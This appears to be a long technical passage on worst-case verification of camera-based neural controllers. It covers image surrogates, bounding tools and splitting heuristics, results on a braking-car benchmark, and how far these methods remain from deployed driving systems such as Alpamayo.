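η = ( W_full − W_dynamics ) / ( W_full − W_true )

Suppose the true tube has a width of 1, the dynamics-only tube 1.2 and the full tube 2. The full tube exceeds the true tube by 1, and 0.8 of that excess disappears when the commands are exact, so η is 80%.

They measured η for ten boxes per task, with sides of 1%, 3% or 10% of the starting set's width:

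| Side of the box | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 38% | 46% | 62% |
| 3% | 68% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 84% |
| Average of all ten | 67% | 75% | 71% | 78% |

The pictures from a very small box are almost identical, so linear bounds on the networks are nearly exact, and much of the small excess comes from the dynamics. With a larger box, the pictures differ more, more neurons can change sign, and the range of commands widens.

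Even the largest boxes were small by the standards of earlier work. For braking, they spanned 20 centimetres and 0.04 metres per second, while a cell in the 2024 grid spanned 60 centimetres and 0.3 metres per second. With cells as large as those in the 2024 grid, the images would probably have caused most of the excess. A proof that keeps splitting its cells ends up with much smaller ones. In the two-variable tasks, Geng and colleagues allowed cells as narrow as 1/256 of the starting set. At that scale, better image bounds would remove perhaps half of the excess.

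In three of the tasks, the dynamics added little width even in absolute terms. The dynamics-only tube was typically 1.01 to 1.47 times as wide as the true one, while the full tube was 1.03 to 7.8 times as wide. The exception was Pendulum, where the dynamics-only tube was 4.6 times as wide as the true one and the full tube was 18.6 times.

### What the share can't separate

Sampling is a minor weakness of this measurement. A grid of states can miss the most extreme command, which makes the dynamics-only tube slightly too narrow and η slightly too high. The true tube is also sampled and slightly too narrow, which lowers η, so the two errors partly cancel. Because both tubes are sampled, neither could be used in a proof, as Geng and colleagues say of the dynamics-only one.

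A bigger difficulty is that errors compound over 20 steps. If the first image makes the set one centimetre too wide, and the interval arithmetic for the dynamics then stretches every set by 10% per step, the extra centimetre grows to about 6 centimetres over the remaining 19 steps. Under η, all 6 centimetres count as image error, even though the growth came from the dynamics.

For Pendulum, the method of accounting changes whether images or dynamics appear to loosen the bounds more. If both of its factors applied to the same box, η would be (18.6 − 4.6)/(18.6 − 1), or 80%. But 18.6 is also 4.6 times 4.0, so we could instead say that the dynamics multiply the width by 4.6 and the images by 4.0, which makes the dynamics the slightly larger source. A fourth tube, with the verifier's range of commands but exact dynamics, would show which description is more accurate, but Geng and colleagues didn't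 build one.

η is therefore best read as the share of the excess that perfect bounds on the networks would remove. That is useful to know when deciding what to improve, but it isn't a physical property of the task. It rests on only three or four boxes of each size, and on the smallest boxes the results varied widely (62% for braking, with a standard deviation of 35 points).

The networks and the dynamics are also simple. A controller with two convolutional layers is far smaller than a real vision network. More layers would probably raise the share of the looseness that comes from the images, and more complicated physics would lower it.

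### Changing only the network bounds

Comparing four bounding tools provides a check that doesn't depend on sampling, because only the network bounds change while the treatment of the dynamics stays the same. The table shows the average width of the computed range of safety margins for each tool (narrower is better) and the time to analyze one box over all 20 steps.

| Tool | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking | Seconds per box |
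|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.695 | 0.315 | 1.533 | 1.960 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Linear bounds, forward and backward | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.847 | 0.624 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| Backward CROWN | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.545 | 0.231 | 53 to 98 |
| StarV | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.571 | 0.205 | 149 to 894 |

The second and third tools use linear bounds. Backward CROWN traces the bounds of every neuron back to the input, including the 18,432 neurons in the surrogate's largest layer. The forward-and-backward version avoids those separate traces by carrying linear bounds forward through the image layers, which made it 53 to 70 times faster. StarV uses approximate star sets, which don't split a set at every neuron whose sign can vary. Its bounds were about as tight as CROWN's, but it was even slower.

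On the braking task, switching from the faster linear bounds to CROWN reduced the average area of the tube by 82%, which confirms that loose network bounds cause most of the excess there. The image share therefore depends on the verifier, since all the values of η were computed with the faster bounds and CROWN would have given lower ones for braking. On CartPole, where the faster bounds already gave a narrow tube, CROWN reduced the area by only a quarter.

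The extra computing time for CROWN's tighter bounds should become more worthwhile as state variables are added. With two variables, the faster tool can analyze 64 smaller boxes, each an eighth as wide in both directions, in about the time CROWN needs for one. With four, splitting a box into 64 makes each side less than three times shorter. Geng and colleagues nevertheless used the faster tool for all their larger proofs, because these need thousands of calls.

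### The price of dropping the latent variables

For comparison, Geng and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network with two latent variables on the same tasks. With the same starting boxes and tool, its ranges of safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as the deterministic surrogate's, and each box took almost twice as long. The network's images and commands were also less accurate on every task.

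On Pendulum, its average range was 1.533 wide, the same as intervals gave for the deterministic surrogate. The two probably match because the controller's output layer limits the torque. Once the computed range covers every torque the limit allows, it contains no information from the camera, and looser bounds on the images barely change it.

The experiment doesn't show that the latent variables alone caused the loose bounds, because the two surrogates were also trained differently. A test with the adversarial generator's latent variables fixed at zero would have separated the two effects. The deterministic surrogate was also less impressive on braking, the only task with a driving scene, where its simulated runs strayed from the real ones by 4.45% of the state range, against 5.26% for the adversarial network.

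More importantly, latent variables add little in these tasks. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, so a surrogate with one image per state matches their problem exactly. On a real road, the image taken 20 metres behind another car also depends on the weather and that car's colour. Without latent variables to represent these differences, a proof covers only one image per state.

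Sometimes an extra state variable could supply the missing information. For the taxiing aircraft, a deterministic surrogate would need the distance travelled along the runway as a third state variable to place the painted dashes correctly. Rain or glare would be harder to add, since no simple number describes them. Geng and colleagues also expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

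The 2024 braking proof, with its narrow latent range, doesn't cover much more than one picture per state either.

### From two state variables to four

Tighter image bounds don't remove the computation that extra state variables add. With four variables, the 2024 braking grid would have 100⁴, or 100 million, cells. If each cell took as long as it did in the grid's three-step analysis, the work would take 3.7 million GPU-hours, or about 430 years on one graphics processor. Ten thousand processors could finish it in 16 days, but with six variables they would need more than 400 years.

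Most of those cells would be unnecessary, because a large cell far from any danger needs no further cutting. Geng and colleagues start from the whole set and cut only the cells that stay undecided. With four variables, it matters a lot which directions they cut, because halving a cell in all four creates 16 pieces and many of the cuts achieve nothing.

They first simulate 1,000 trajectories and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin at untried starting states and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. If the predicted margin changes sign within an undecided cell, the cell probably contains both safe and unsafe starts, so the software cuts it in the direction in which the prediction changes most. The software also uses the model to check large cells with a comfortable predicted margin first and to skip verifier calls that are likely to fail. Only the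 verifier decides that a cell is safe, so a poor prediction wastes time without making the proof wrong.

All other undecided cells are treated as loose, and for these they introduced action-guided splitting. For each direction d, the software imagines cutting the cell in half, simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the commands:

S(d) = Σ | u₁(t) − u₂(t) |

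Here u₁(t) and u₂(t) are the commands at step t in the two simulations. The software then makes the cut with the largest sum. A large sum means the controller's commands differ a lot between the two halves, so separating them should narrow the range of commands.

The simulations have to cover the whole horizon because the camera captures only two of CartPole's four variables, the cart's position and the pole's angle, but neither velocity. Suppose two carts start at the same place with velocities that differ by 0.1 metres per second. Their first pictures are identical, so their first commands are too. After 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, the carts are about 4 centimetres apart and the controller receives two different pictures.

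In the braking task, the brake gain and the base deceleration are not visible in the images. They represent brake wear and road friction and stay constant during a run, so they are more like unknown parameters than extra changing variables. CartPole is the only one of the four tasks in which four variables change during a run.

With 800 seconds on an ordinary processor and the same statistical model throughout, the rules for choosing a cut left these shares of the starting set undecided:

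| Direction of the cut in loose cells | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in commands over the horizon | 8.18% | 55.55% |
| Widest side of the cell | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| All four directions at once | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Largest change in the predicted safety margin | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Largest effect on the current command | 86.11% | 83.25% |

The last rule, which Geng and colleagues adapted from work on single networks, never cut along a variable that the current picture doesn't show. In CartPole, the rule based on the safety margin made only 6% of its cuts along the cart's velocity, because that velocity hardly affects whether the pole falls. Action-guided splitting made 34% of its cuts along that variable. Its advantage disappeared in MountainCar and Pendulum, which have two state variables. It left about 1% of MountainCar and 4% of Pendulum undecided, almost the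 same as the best alternative.

The CartPole result required about 11,800 verifier calls. Each call took far less time than in the comparison of tools, presumably because the software processed many cells together. A uniform grid at the finest width allowed, 1/64 of the starting set in each direction, would have 16.8 million cells, so adaptive cutting saves a great deal of work. However, the starting set was already small, and the horizon was only 0.4 seconds.

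The savings depend on the task, as braking shows. About 80% of random starts satisfied the property, but the software could decide only 44% of the starting set. Cells that straddle the boundary between good and bad starts can't explain most of the gap, because at the finest width they would fill only a few percent of the volume. Most of the remaining cells were still too large for the bounds to be conclusive when time ran out.

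### Twelve state variables without a camera

Tools for controllers that read the exact state handle more variables. The benchmarks that Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, collected had two to six. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of an annual competition whose largest systems have twelve. Some of its results show how loosely difficulty follows the number of variables:

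| System | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved that it reaches and holds its altitude, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool succeeded |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | One tool succeeded, for a smaller starting set |

The quadrotor has three times as many variables as CartPole but a tenth as many control steps. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about CartPole. It took 227 seconds and had to shrink the starting set to 40% of its width in each direction, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the other tools failed because of the high control frequency. In the docking task, which has linear dynamics, they attribute the difficulty to a nonlinear limit on the spacecraft's speed.

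CORA could handle the quadrotor because it follows one set from the start to the end of the horizon instead of laying a grid over the state space, which would need 10²⁴ cells with a hundred intervals in each of twelve variables. It stores the set as a polynomial zonotope, a curved shape that records how the variables depend on each other. The computation needed for many operations on such a shape grows only polynomially as variables are added. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, also followed sets, but had to cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces, which helps explain its 58 minutes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of six variables a hundredfold.

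The number of state variables therefore becomes an obstacle only when the bounds are so loose that the verifier has to cut the starting set into small cells. With a camera in the loop, the images loosen the bounds most when the cells are large. The competition's controllers avoid this problem because they have fewer than a thousand neurons and don't process pixels. Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can also help. In a robot navigation task, CORA needed 2.3 seconds for a controller trained this way and 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

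The narrow starting sets also make the newer results look stronger in this comparison than they are. Six of the quadrotor's twelve variables start at exactly zero, and the proof covers one five-second flight. The 2021 and 2024 grids covered most of the states their vehicles could be in, and their guarantees had no time limit.

For small controllers that read the state, Akinwande and colleagues conclude in *Closing the Loop* that most of the looseness comes instead from the dynamics. They tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on discrete-time versions of most of the competition's systems. CLIPPER can reduce looseness either by refining its bounds on the dynamics or by splitting a neuron, and it chooses the option with the larger estimated improvement. In these tests it chose to refine the dynamics every time.

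The choice alone is weak evidence, because CLIPPER never split a neuron on the 2024 braking car either, although that car's dynamics are linear and leave nothing to refine. More direct evidence comes from a simple car model whose controller has 500 neurons. In CLIPPER's first pass, only 7 of them had inputs that could change sign, so the network's bounds were nearly exact. But the starting set was only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 in heading and speed, and a set that small would keep most neurons' inputs from changing sign in a larger network too.

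## Colour images and a fully decided braking benchmark, September 2026

The 2024 analysis of the braking car left 38.7% of the grid undecided at 20 pictures per second. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett decided every cell of that grid, and more than 80% of the grid for a car with a colour camera. They reused the 2024 networks for the grey images but needed a new surrogate for the colour ones, because the 2024 colour generator was too large for their verifier.

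### A surrogate with the height of the sun as an input

Geng and colleagues had dropped latent variables, which generators use to make images more varied, because a proof needs a narrow and physically meaningful set of images. Akinwande and colleagues kept one latent variable for the colour camera and tied it to the sun's altitude above the horizon. They call their surrogate a stochastic world model. A world model is a network that predicts what a vehicle will observe, and "stochastic" means that the image can vary even when the state is fixed.

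The network is small. A linear layer turns the state into 32 feature maps of 4 by 4 values. Three convolutional stages enlarge the maps to 32 by 32 and reduce their number to 8, and a last convolution turns them into colours. The sun's altitude z acts on the feature maps by scaling and shifting them, so a map F becomes

γ(z) · F + β(z)

where training determines γ and β. A map that responds to the road surface, for example, could become stronger at noon and weaker at dusk while the road stays in the same place. The whole surrogate has 28,591 parameters, 135 times fewer than the 3.86 million of the 2024 colour generator.

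Akinwande and colleagues trained it on frames from simulated drives in CARLA, with the sun anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. Training took about 30 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. They then compared world models with the older generators on frames held back from training:

| Images | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
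| Taxiing, grey | 2021 distilled generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, grey | Small world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing, grey | Large world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | 2024 generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | 2024 generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

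The pixel error ranges from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. The 2024 generators roughly matched the average brightness of the driving scene but lost much of its structure.

The colour comparison is a little unfair to the older generator. The world model received the sun's recorded altitude for every frame, while the generator's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range. On the grey braking images, where the world model did not receive the sun's altitude, its pixel error was 10% lower than the generator's, compared with 38% lower on the colour images. The older generators were also trained on a different, unpublished set of frames, so any difference in camera settings or weather would put them at a disadvantage.

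A range of sun altitudes has a physical meaning, unlike a range of a generator's latent variables. An engineer can look up when the sun is between 20 and 40 degrees above the horizon. But no other condition, such as rain or the colour of the parked car, has its own input, and all the training frames came from one simulated town.

### How the procedure decides a cell

The first stage, falsification, looks for crashes. As in 2024, the software simulates 5,000 random samples from each cell, but it then adds a targeted search in five rounds. On the grey benchmark, this stage found crashes in 3,464 cells, one more than Cai and colleagues found.

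Forward analysis then starts from the whole cell and bounds the distance and speed after one control step. The resulting box becomes the starting set for the next step. The software doesn't round the box out to grid cells, so the car that crawled across 60 metres in the 2024 analysis now moves only a few centimetres. The software proves a cell safe if the upper bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on distance is still positive.

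If the distance bound reaches zero first, the software searches for tighter linear bounds and cuts the cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces. The smallest pieces span 10 centimetres and 0.05 metres per second. Every piece must pass before the cell counts as proved.

The next stage, symbolic analysis, carries linear bounds through many control steps at once, with separate latent variables for each step. This keeps track of how later states depend on the starting state, which forward analysis loses each time it computes a new box. The unrolling of 2024 used the same idea. On the grey benchmark, the software could spend up to an hour on this stage.

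Backward analysis starts from the crash and identifies which earlier states could lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a given set from states that must reach it. The difference matters when the same state can have several successors, for example because the camera image can vary. A state may reach a crash if at least one of its possible trajectories ends in a crash, and a safety proof has to rule out every such state. Finding these states is hard in general because it requires working backwards through the network, from a command to all the inputs that could produce it.

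*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions by dividing the time horizon into forward steps from the starting set and backward steps from the unsafe set. If the computed sets do not overlap, no trajectory from the starting set can end in a crash.

For the braking car, the backward half can be easy because the car slows down even without commanded braking. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the obstacle and moving at 16 metres per second. It needs 51 metres to stop without commanded braking, so the proof has to involve the camera. But suppose forward analysis shows that after 1.5 seconds the car is still at least 20.5 metres away and moving no faster than 10 metres per second. It then needs at most 20 metres to stop without commanded braking, so the rest of the drive is safe whatever the camera sees.

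### All 10,000 grey cells

The procedure proved 6,536 cells of the grey benchmark safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. The next table shows which analysis decided each cell and also covers the unfinished colour benchmark.

| Outcome | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crash | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved with tighter bounds or smaller pieces | 551 | 156 |
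| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The work on the grey benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours on H100 processors, or about six weeks on a single processor. About 1,030 of those hours went to the 3,868 cells that had been open since 2024. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 hours in total, or at most 13 seconds each. Cai and colleagues' total was 374 hours, but they didn't say which processors they used.

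Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells, more than half of all proved cells, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved. Almost exactly 3,774 cells are safe even if the network never commands any braking. On the grey benchmark, backward analysis therefore seems to have found the cells where the camera doesn't matter, and it was useful because it settled them with little computation.

The main advance is in the other 2,762 proved cells, where the car must brake and the proof must show that its networks make it brake. All of these cells were previously undecided. They took about 22 minutes each, assuming the easy cells took almost no time.

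The horizon was 238 control steps, or 11.9 seconds, compared with 20 steps in Geng and colleagues' tests. Without commanded braking, the car loses 0.1265 metres per second in each step, so even a car that starts at 30 metres per second stops within 238 steps. A longer horizon would add nothing because the proof already covers every drive to its end.

The guarantee depends on the computer's arithmetic. The software calculated the network bounds with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software. They logged differences between 32-bit and 64-bit results to catch such errors, and made the final safe-or-unsafe comparisons in 64-bit arithmetic. Near 60 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 millimetres apart, so rounding the distance at every step would add less than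 a millimetre of error over the whole horizon. Errors inside the networks could be larger.

A related problem affects the car's own computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. One reason is that the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add in different orders, and the researchers knew of no verifier that fully accounts for this.

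### Was multi-step error the right diagnosis?

Cai and colleagues had blamed the undecided cells mainly on multi-step error. If they were right, symbolic analysis should have been the most valuable stage, because it is the only one that does not start again from an enlarged set. But it decided only three grey cells and no colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues say they do not yet know why it helps so little.

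The count of three for symbolic analysis may be low partly because of how the table assigns cells. It includes only cells left over after forward analysis and smaller pieces had settled almost everything that symbolic analysis could have worked on. But symbolic analysis also did poorly in *Closing the Loop*, where far more cells were still open. It settled 9 of the 3,868 open cells, while forward analysis settled 44, with some overlap.

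The car's dynamics suggest another reason. The most dangerous state in a box is the corner with the shortest distance to the obstacle and the highest speed, and in the starting cell a car can actually be in that state. One step later, the shortest distance in the computed box is exactly that of a car that started from that corner. The highest speed may be an overestimate, because the analysis uses the weakest braking command anywhere in the box. But the braking command probably varies little within a piece only 10 centimetres long, so the corner of the computed box stays close to the state of a real car. Tracking where each state came from would then improve the bounds very little.

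This wouldn't carry over to every vehicle. When a vehicle turns, its set of possible states rotates, and an upright box around the rotated set includes corners that no trajectory reaches. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues suspect this is why their boxes did worse than CORA's more flexible shapes on a unicycle and a navigating robot. Symbolic analysis might therefore help more with the taxiing aircraft than with the braking car.

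The diagnosis still looks right for the 2024 method, but removing the rounding was not enough. Forward analysis in *Closing the Loop* didn't round to the grid either, and it settled only 44 cells, while the later version settled 2,208. Neither version links states across steps, so the improvement most likely came from tighter bounds within each step. The later work also took more time, about 16 minutes per open cell instead of 2.

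The remaining cells did not need the additional splitting on neurons that Akinwande and colleagues expected in *Closing the Loop*. The whole grey benchmark ran with neuron splitting switched off.

### The colour car

The colour version uses the same braking controller, grid and control frequency as the grey one. Compared with the 2024 colour system, the world model replaces the image generator, and a convolutional perception network with 98,000 parameters replaces one with attention layers and 1.73 million parameters. The result is therefore new evidence about colour images, but it doesn't complete the proof for the 2024 colour system, which ran at 10 pictures per second.

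So far the procedure has decided 82% of the grid in 550 GPU-hours, proving 4,677 cells safe and finding crashes in 3,498. Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 have not yet been analysed, and three have been through the procedure without a result.

The proof is less complete than the figure of 82% suggests. The colour car has the same brakes as the grey one, so the same 3,774 cells are safe without commanded braking. Excluding those and the cells with a crash, 2,728 cells need a proof that the networks brake in time. The procedure has proved 903 of them, about a third.

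Backward analysis contributed more here than on the grey benchmark. It proved 4,216 cells, so the car must brake at some point in at least 442 of them. Backward analysis starts from the last set that forward analysis produced, so the software probably proved the early braking first and then showed that the rest of the drive was safe in any case.

Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The grey benchmark took 160 hours for the first 80% of its cells and 880 for the last 20%. The colour benchmark took about 3.4 times as long as the grey one for a similar share of its cells, so the estimate is 3.4 times the grey total. This assumes that hard cells take longer than easy ones by the same factor in colour as in grey, which nobody has tested. The 3.4 ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the surrogate, the perception network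 and several time limits changed too.

### Why the older colour generator ran out of memory

Akinwande and colleagues also tried the 2024 colour generator, but the verification problem didn't fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. One of the generator's layers produces 256 feature maps of 32 by 32 values, or 262,144 values. To bound them all at once, a verifier may need to record how each one depends on every value in an earlier layer of the same size. That takes 69 billion coefficients, or 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest layer of the world model has about 8,200 values, so the same calculation gives 0.27 gigabytes.

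These are worst cases. Convolutions connect only nearby values, so many coefficients are zero, and a verifier can process the table in parts if it has enough time. Cai and colleagues got results with this generator at 10 pictures per second, so the memory limit depends on the verification method as well as the generator. But memory can still grow with the square of the layer size, so a small surrogate is valuable for the memory it saves, even if it saves no time.

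### The cost of attention layers

To measure how much harder attention makes verification, Akinwande and colleagues spent about 10 GPU-hours on each of three perception networks, using the same colour world model. They started with a block of 100 cells in which the car was 10.8 to 16.8 metres from the obstacle and moving at 8.7 to 11.7 metres per second. None of these cells passes the no-braking test, so every proof has to include the perception network.

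| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Time per proved cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Full size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.17 m |

The convolutional network finished the block and continued to other cells. The software processed the cells with the most room first, so it ran the attention networks only on the easier ones, and the real difference in computing time may be larger. If the full-size network took 12 times as long as the convolutional one on the whole benchmark, the projected 3,600 GPU-hours would become about 43,000.

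At equal size, attention doubled the time per cell without making the distance estimates more accurate. The full-size network was more than twice as accurate, but it had 15 times as many parameters as the small one. The test didn't include a convolutional network of that size, so it can't show whether the accuracy came from attention or from size alone.

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. In an ordinary layer, the inputs are uncertain but the weights are fixed, so the result is linear and only the activation functions add error. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each position in the image, then scores every pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query and the other's key. Both vectors depend on the image, so both are uncertain. The attention layer in the 2024 colour generator has a 16 by 16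 grid of positions, which gives 65,536 pairs.

Let q and k be two such factors, each between −1 and 1. One valid linear upper bound on their product is

q · k ≤ 1 + q − k

At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, but the bound is 3. The mirror-image bound, 1 − q + k, is exact at that corner and just as far off at the opposite one. Taking the smaller of the two bounds would be exact at all four corners, but the result has a crease and is no longer a single linear formula. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the crease as a ReLU:

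q · k ≤ 1 + q − k − ReLU(2q − 2k)

Existing methods for choosing good linear bounds on a ReLU then work for attention too. Using them this way gave tighter results on most of the 1,400 test problems, all of which involved text classifiers rather than images.

The world model's scaling step also multiplies two uncertain numbers when a proof covers a range of sun altitudes. But one of those numbers depends only on the sun, and each value needs just one such multiplication rather than a comparison with every other position.

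An attention layer uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into weights that add up to 1. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from this step. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) attribute the difficulty to softmax because it makes every weight depend on every score. They found a fast way to compute the exact worst case for softmax when each score has its own range. In one test on images of handwritten zeros and ones, each cut into 16 patches, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20% to 78%. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), published half a year later, attributes the difficulty to the scores alone, because bounds on softmax don't get worse as the number of positions grows.

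The two positions differ less than they seem to. The large improvement on handwritten digits shows that poor softmax bounds cause proofs to fail. But, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also say, once the softmax step is exact, any further tightening has to use information that separate score ranges leave out, such as the fact that all the scores come from the same image.

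## The distance to deployed autonomy systems

The colour car of September 2026 brakes using 32-by-32-pixel images, and its perception network and controller together have about 220,000 parameters. Systems that drive real cars are far larger, although few companies publish enough figures to compare. NVIDIA has published unusually detailed figures for its Alpamayo driving models.

### Alpamayo, Waymo and openpilot

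An Alpamayo model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and plans a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version that writes explanations. NVIDIA tested that version in a car that drove through city traffic without human intervention.

The released version of Alpamayo has about 11.08 billion parameters. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes 576 million to the vision encoder, 8.2 billion to the language model, and 2.28 billion to the decoder that produces the path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), which analyses NVIDIA's code, gives the input for each decision as 16 images, the four latest from each of four cameras, at 10 images per second. NVIDIA's example image measures 448 by 280 pixels, so one colour image of that size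 has 376,320 values and all 16 have 6.0 million.

The vision encoder first turns each image into 160 tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. The language model reads these and writes an explanation, which was about 40 tokens long in NVIDIA's timing test. The decoder then refines random noise in 10 steps into 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and curvature for a tenth of a second. With 5 refinement steps instead of 10, NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds for the whole process, including 70 milliseconds for the explanation.

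Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera sensor for its robotaxis. With three colour values per pixel, one image has 51 million values, over eight times as many as Alpamayo's 16 images combined. However, driving software often shrinks images before passing them to a network. Each car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Electrek.

comma.ai's openpilot adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Its driving model runs 20 times per second, the same rate as the braking benchmark. For *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trained the driving model entirely inside a learned simulator, a neural network that generates driving video. Such a simulator does the same job as the surrogate in a proof. comma.ai had already enlarged it to 1 billion parameters in an earlier release, which makes it about 35,000 times the size of the colour car's surrogate.

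### How large the gap is on each measure

The next table compares Alpamayo with the largest value that any closed loop with a worst-case proof has reached on each measure.

| Measure | Largest verified | Alpamayo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in one image | 9,216 | 376,320 | 41 |
| Image values per decision | 9,216 | 6.0 million | 650 |
| Parameters, without the surrogate | 1.85 million | 11.08 billion | 6,000 |
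| State variables of the vehicle | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Control steps | 238 | 200 | 0.8 |

The verified values come from different systems. The largest images and the four state variables are from Geng and colleagues' tests. The parameter count is from the 2024 transformer car at 10 pictures per second, and the 238 steps are from the 2026 braking cars. Compared with the 2026 colour car alone, Alpamayo has about 2,000 times as many image values per decision, 50,000 times as many parameters and twice as many state variables.

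The smallest gap is in time horizon. NVIDIA's simulated tests lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps at 10 decisions per second. An hour's drive at that rate would have 36,000 steps, but the 2021 taxiing proof had no time limit, so the length of a drive isn't an obstacle in principle.

The largest gap is in the number of parameters. Based on the 2026 tests of attention, verifying a perception network with 1.73 million parameters on the full colour benchmark would take about 43,000 GPU-hours. If computing time grew in proportion to parameters, a network of Alpamayo's size would need about 275 million GPU-hours. A hundred thousand GPUs could do that in about four months, so computing power alone doesn't rule it out. This assumes the bounds stay as tight in a network 6,400 times larger, and the result would still cover only one car approaching one parked car.

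The ratio of 1 for state variables is misleading, because it counts only the position, heading and speed of the car itself.

### What a driving system adds to the loop

In the verified loops, the next state is x(k+1) = f( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) ), where P is the camera, C the controller, f the dynamics and e the surroundings. Every term is larger in a real driving system.

Extra cameras enlarge P and the input to C, but they add no state variables, because all the images depend on the same position and surroundings. The surrogate does have to produce images that agree with each other. If a verifier bounds each image separately, it also covers impossible cases, such as a pedestrian who is on the kerb in one camera's image and in the road in another's. Lidars and radars would need their own surrogates.

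*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tests the later Alpamayo 1.5 with 16 past vehicle states, covering 1.6 seconds, as input alongside the images. The next command then depends on where the car has been, so the state x in the proof must grow to include that history. With four variables each, the 16 states contain 64 numbers. The oldest state, plus an acceleration and a curvature for each of the next 15 steps, determines the rest. That leaves 34 independent numbers, which is still far too many for a grid.

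Many driving systems also have a tracking module, which keeps a list of nearby vehicles and updates it with each image. The list becomes part of x. The module must decide whether each vehicle in a new image is already on the list, and when either answer is possible, the verifier has to analyze both cases.

Computing time also adds to x. The verified loops assume that a command takes effect the moment the camera takes the picture. In 99 milliseconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels about 3 metres. A proof that allows for this delay must also track the command still in effect.

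Planning adds more to C than extra parameters. Alpamayo's language model chooses each token of its explanation from a vocabulary of about 156,000, judging by the size of its output layer, and the planned path depends on the explanation. If the images from one cell of states allowed just two choices at each of 40 positions, there would be 2^40 possible explanations, about a trillion. The path starts from noise, which adds 128 random numbers that act as latent variables inside the controller. They come from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a worst-case proof would have to exclude extreme values. The proof would also have to propagate bounds through the 2.28-billion-parameter decoder ten times. Alpamayo outputs only a path, which a separate controller in NVIDIA's simulations turns into steering and braking by solving an optimization problem.

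Other road users enlarge x, f and e. Each moving car adds about four state variables, so five other cars bring the total to 24. Their drivers also make choices that nobody can predict. A proof that had to cover everything another driver might do would always fail, because that driver could ram the car on purpose. The proof therefore needs assumptions, such as a limit on how hard others accelerate, and someone has to justify them. NVIDIA's simulator avoids this problem because its traffic follows recorded paths and doesn't react to the car.

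### A single network outside the loop

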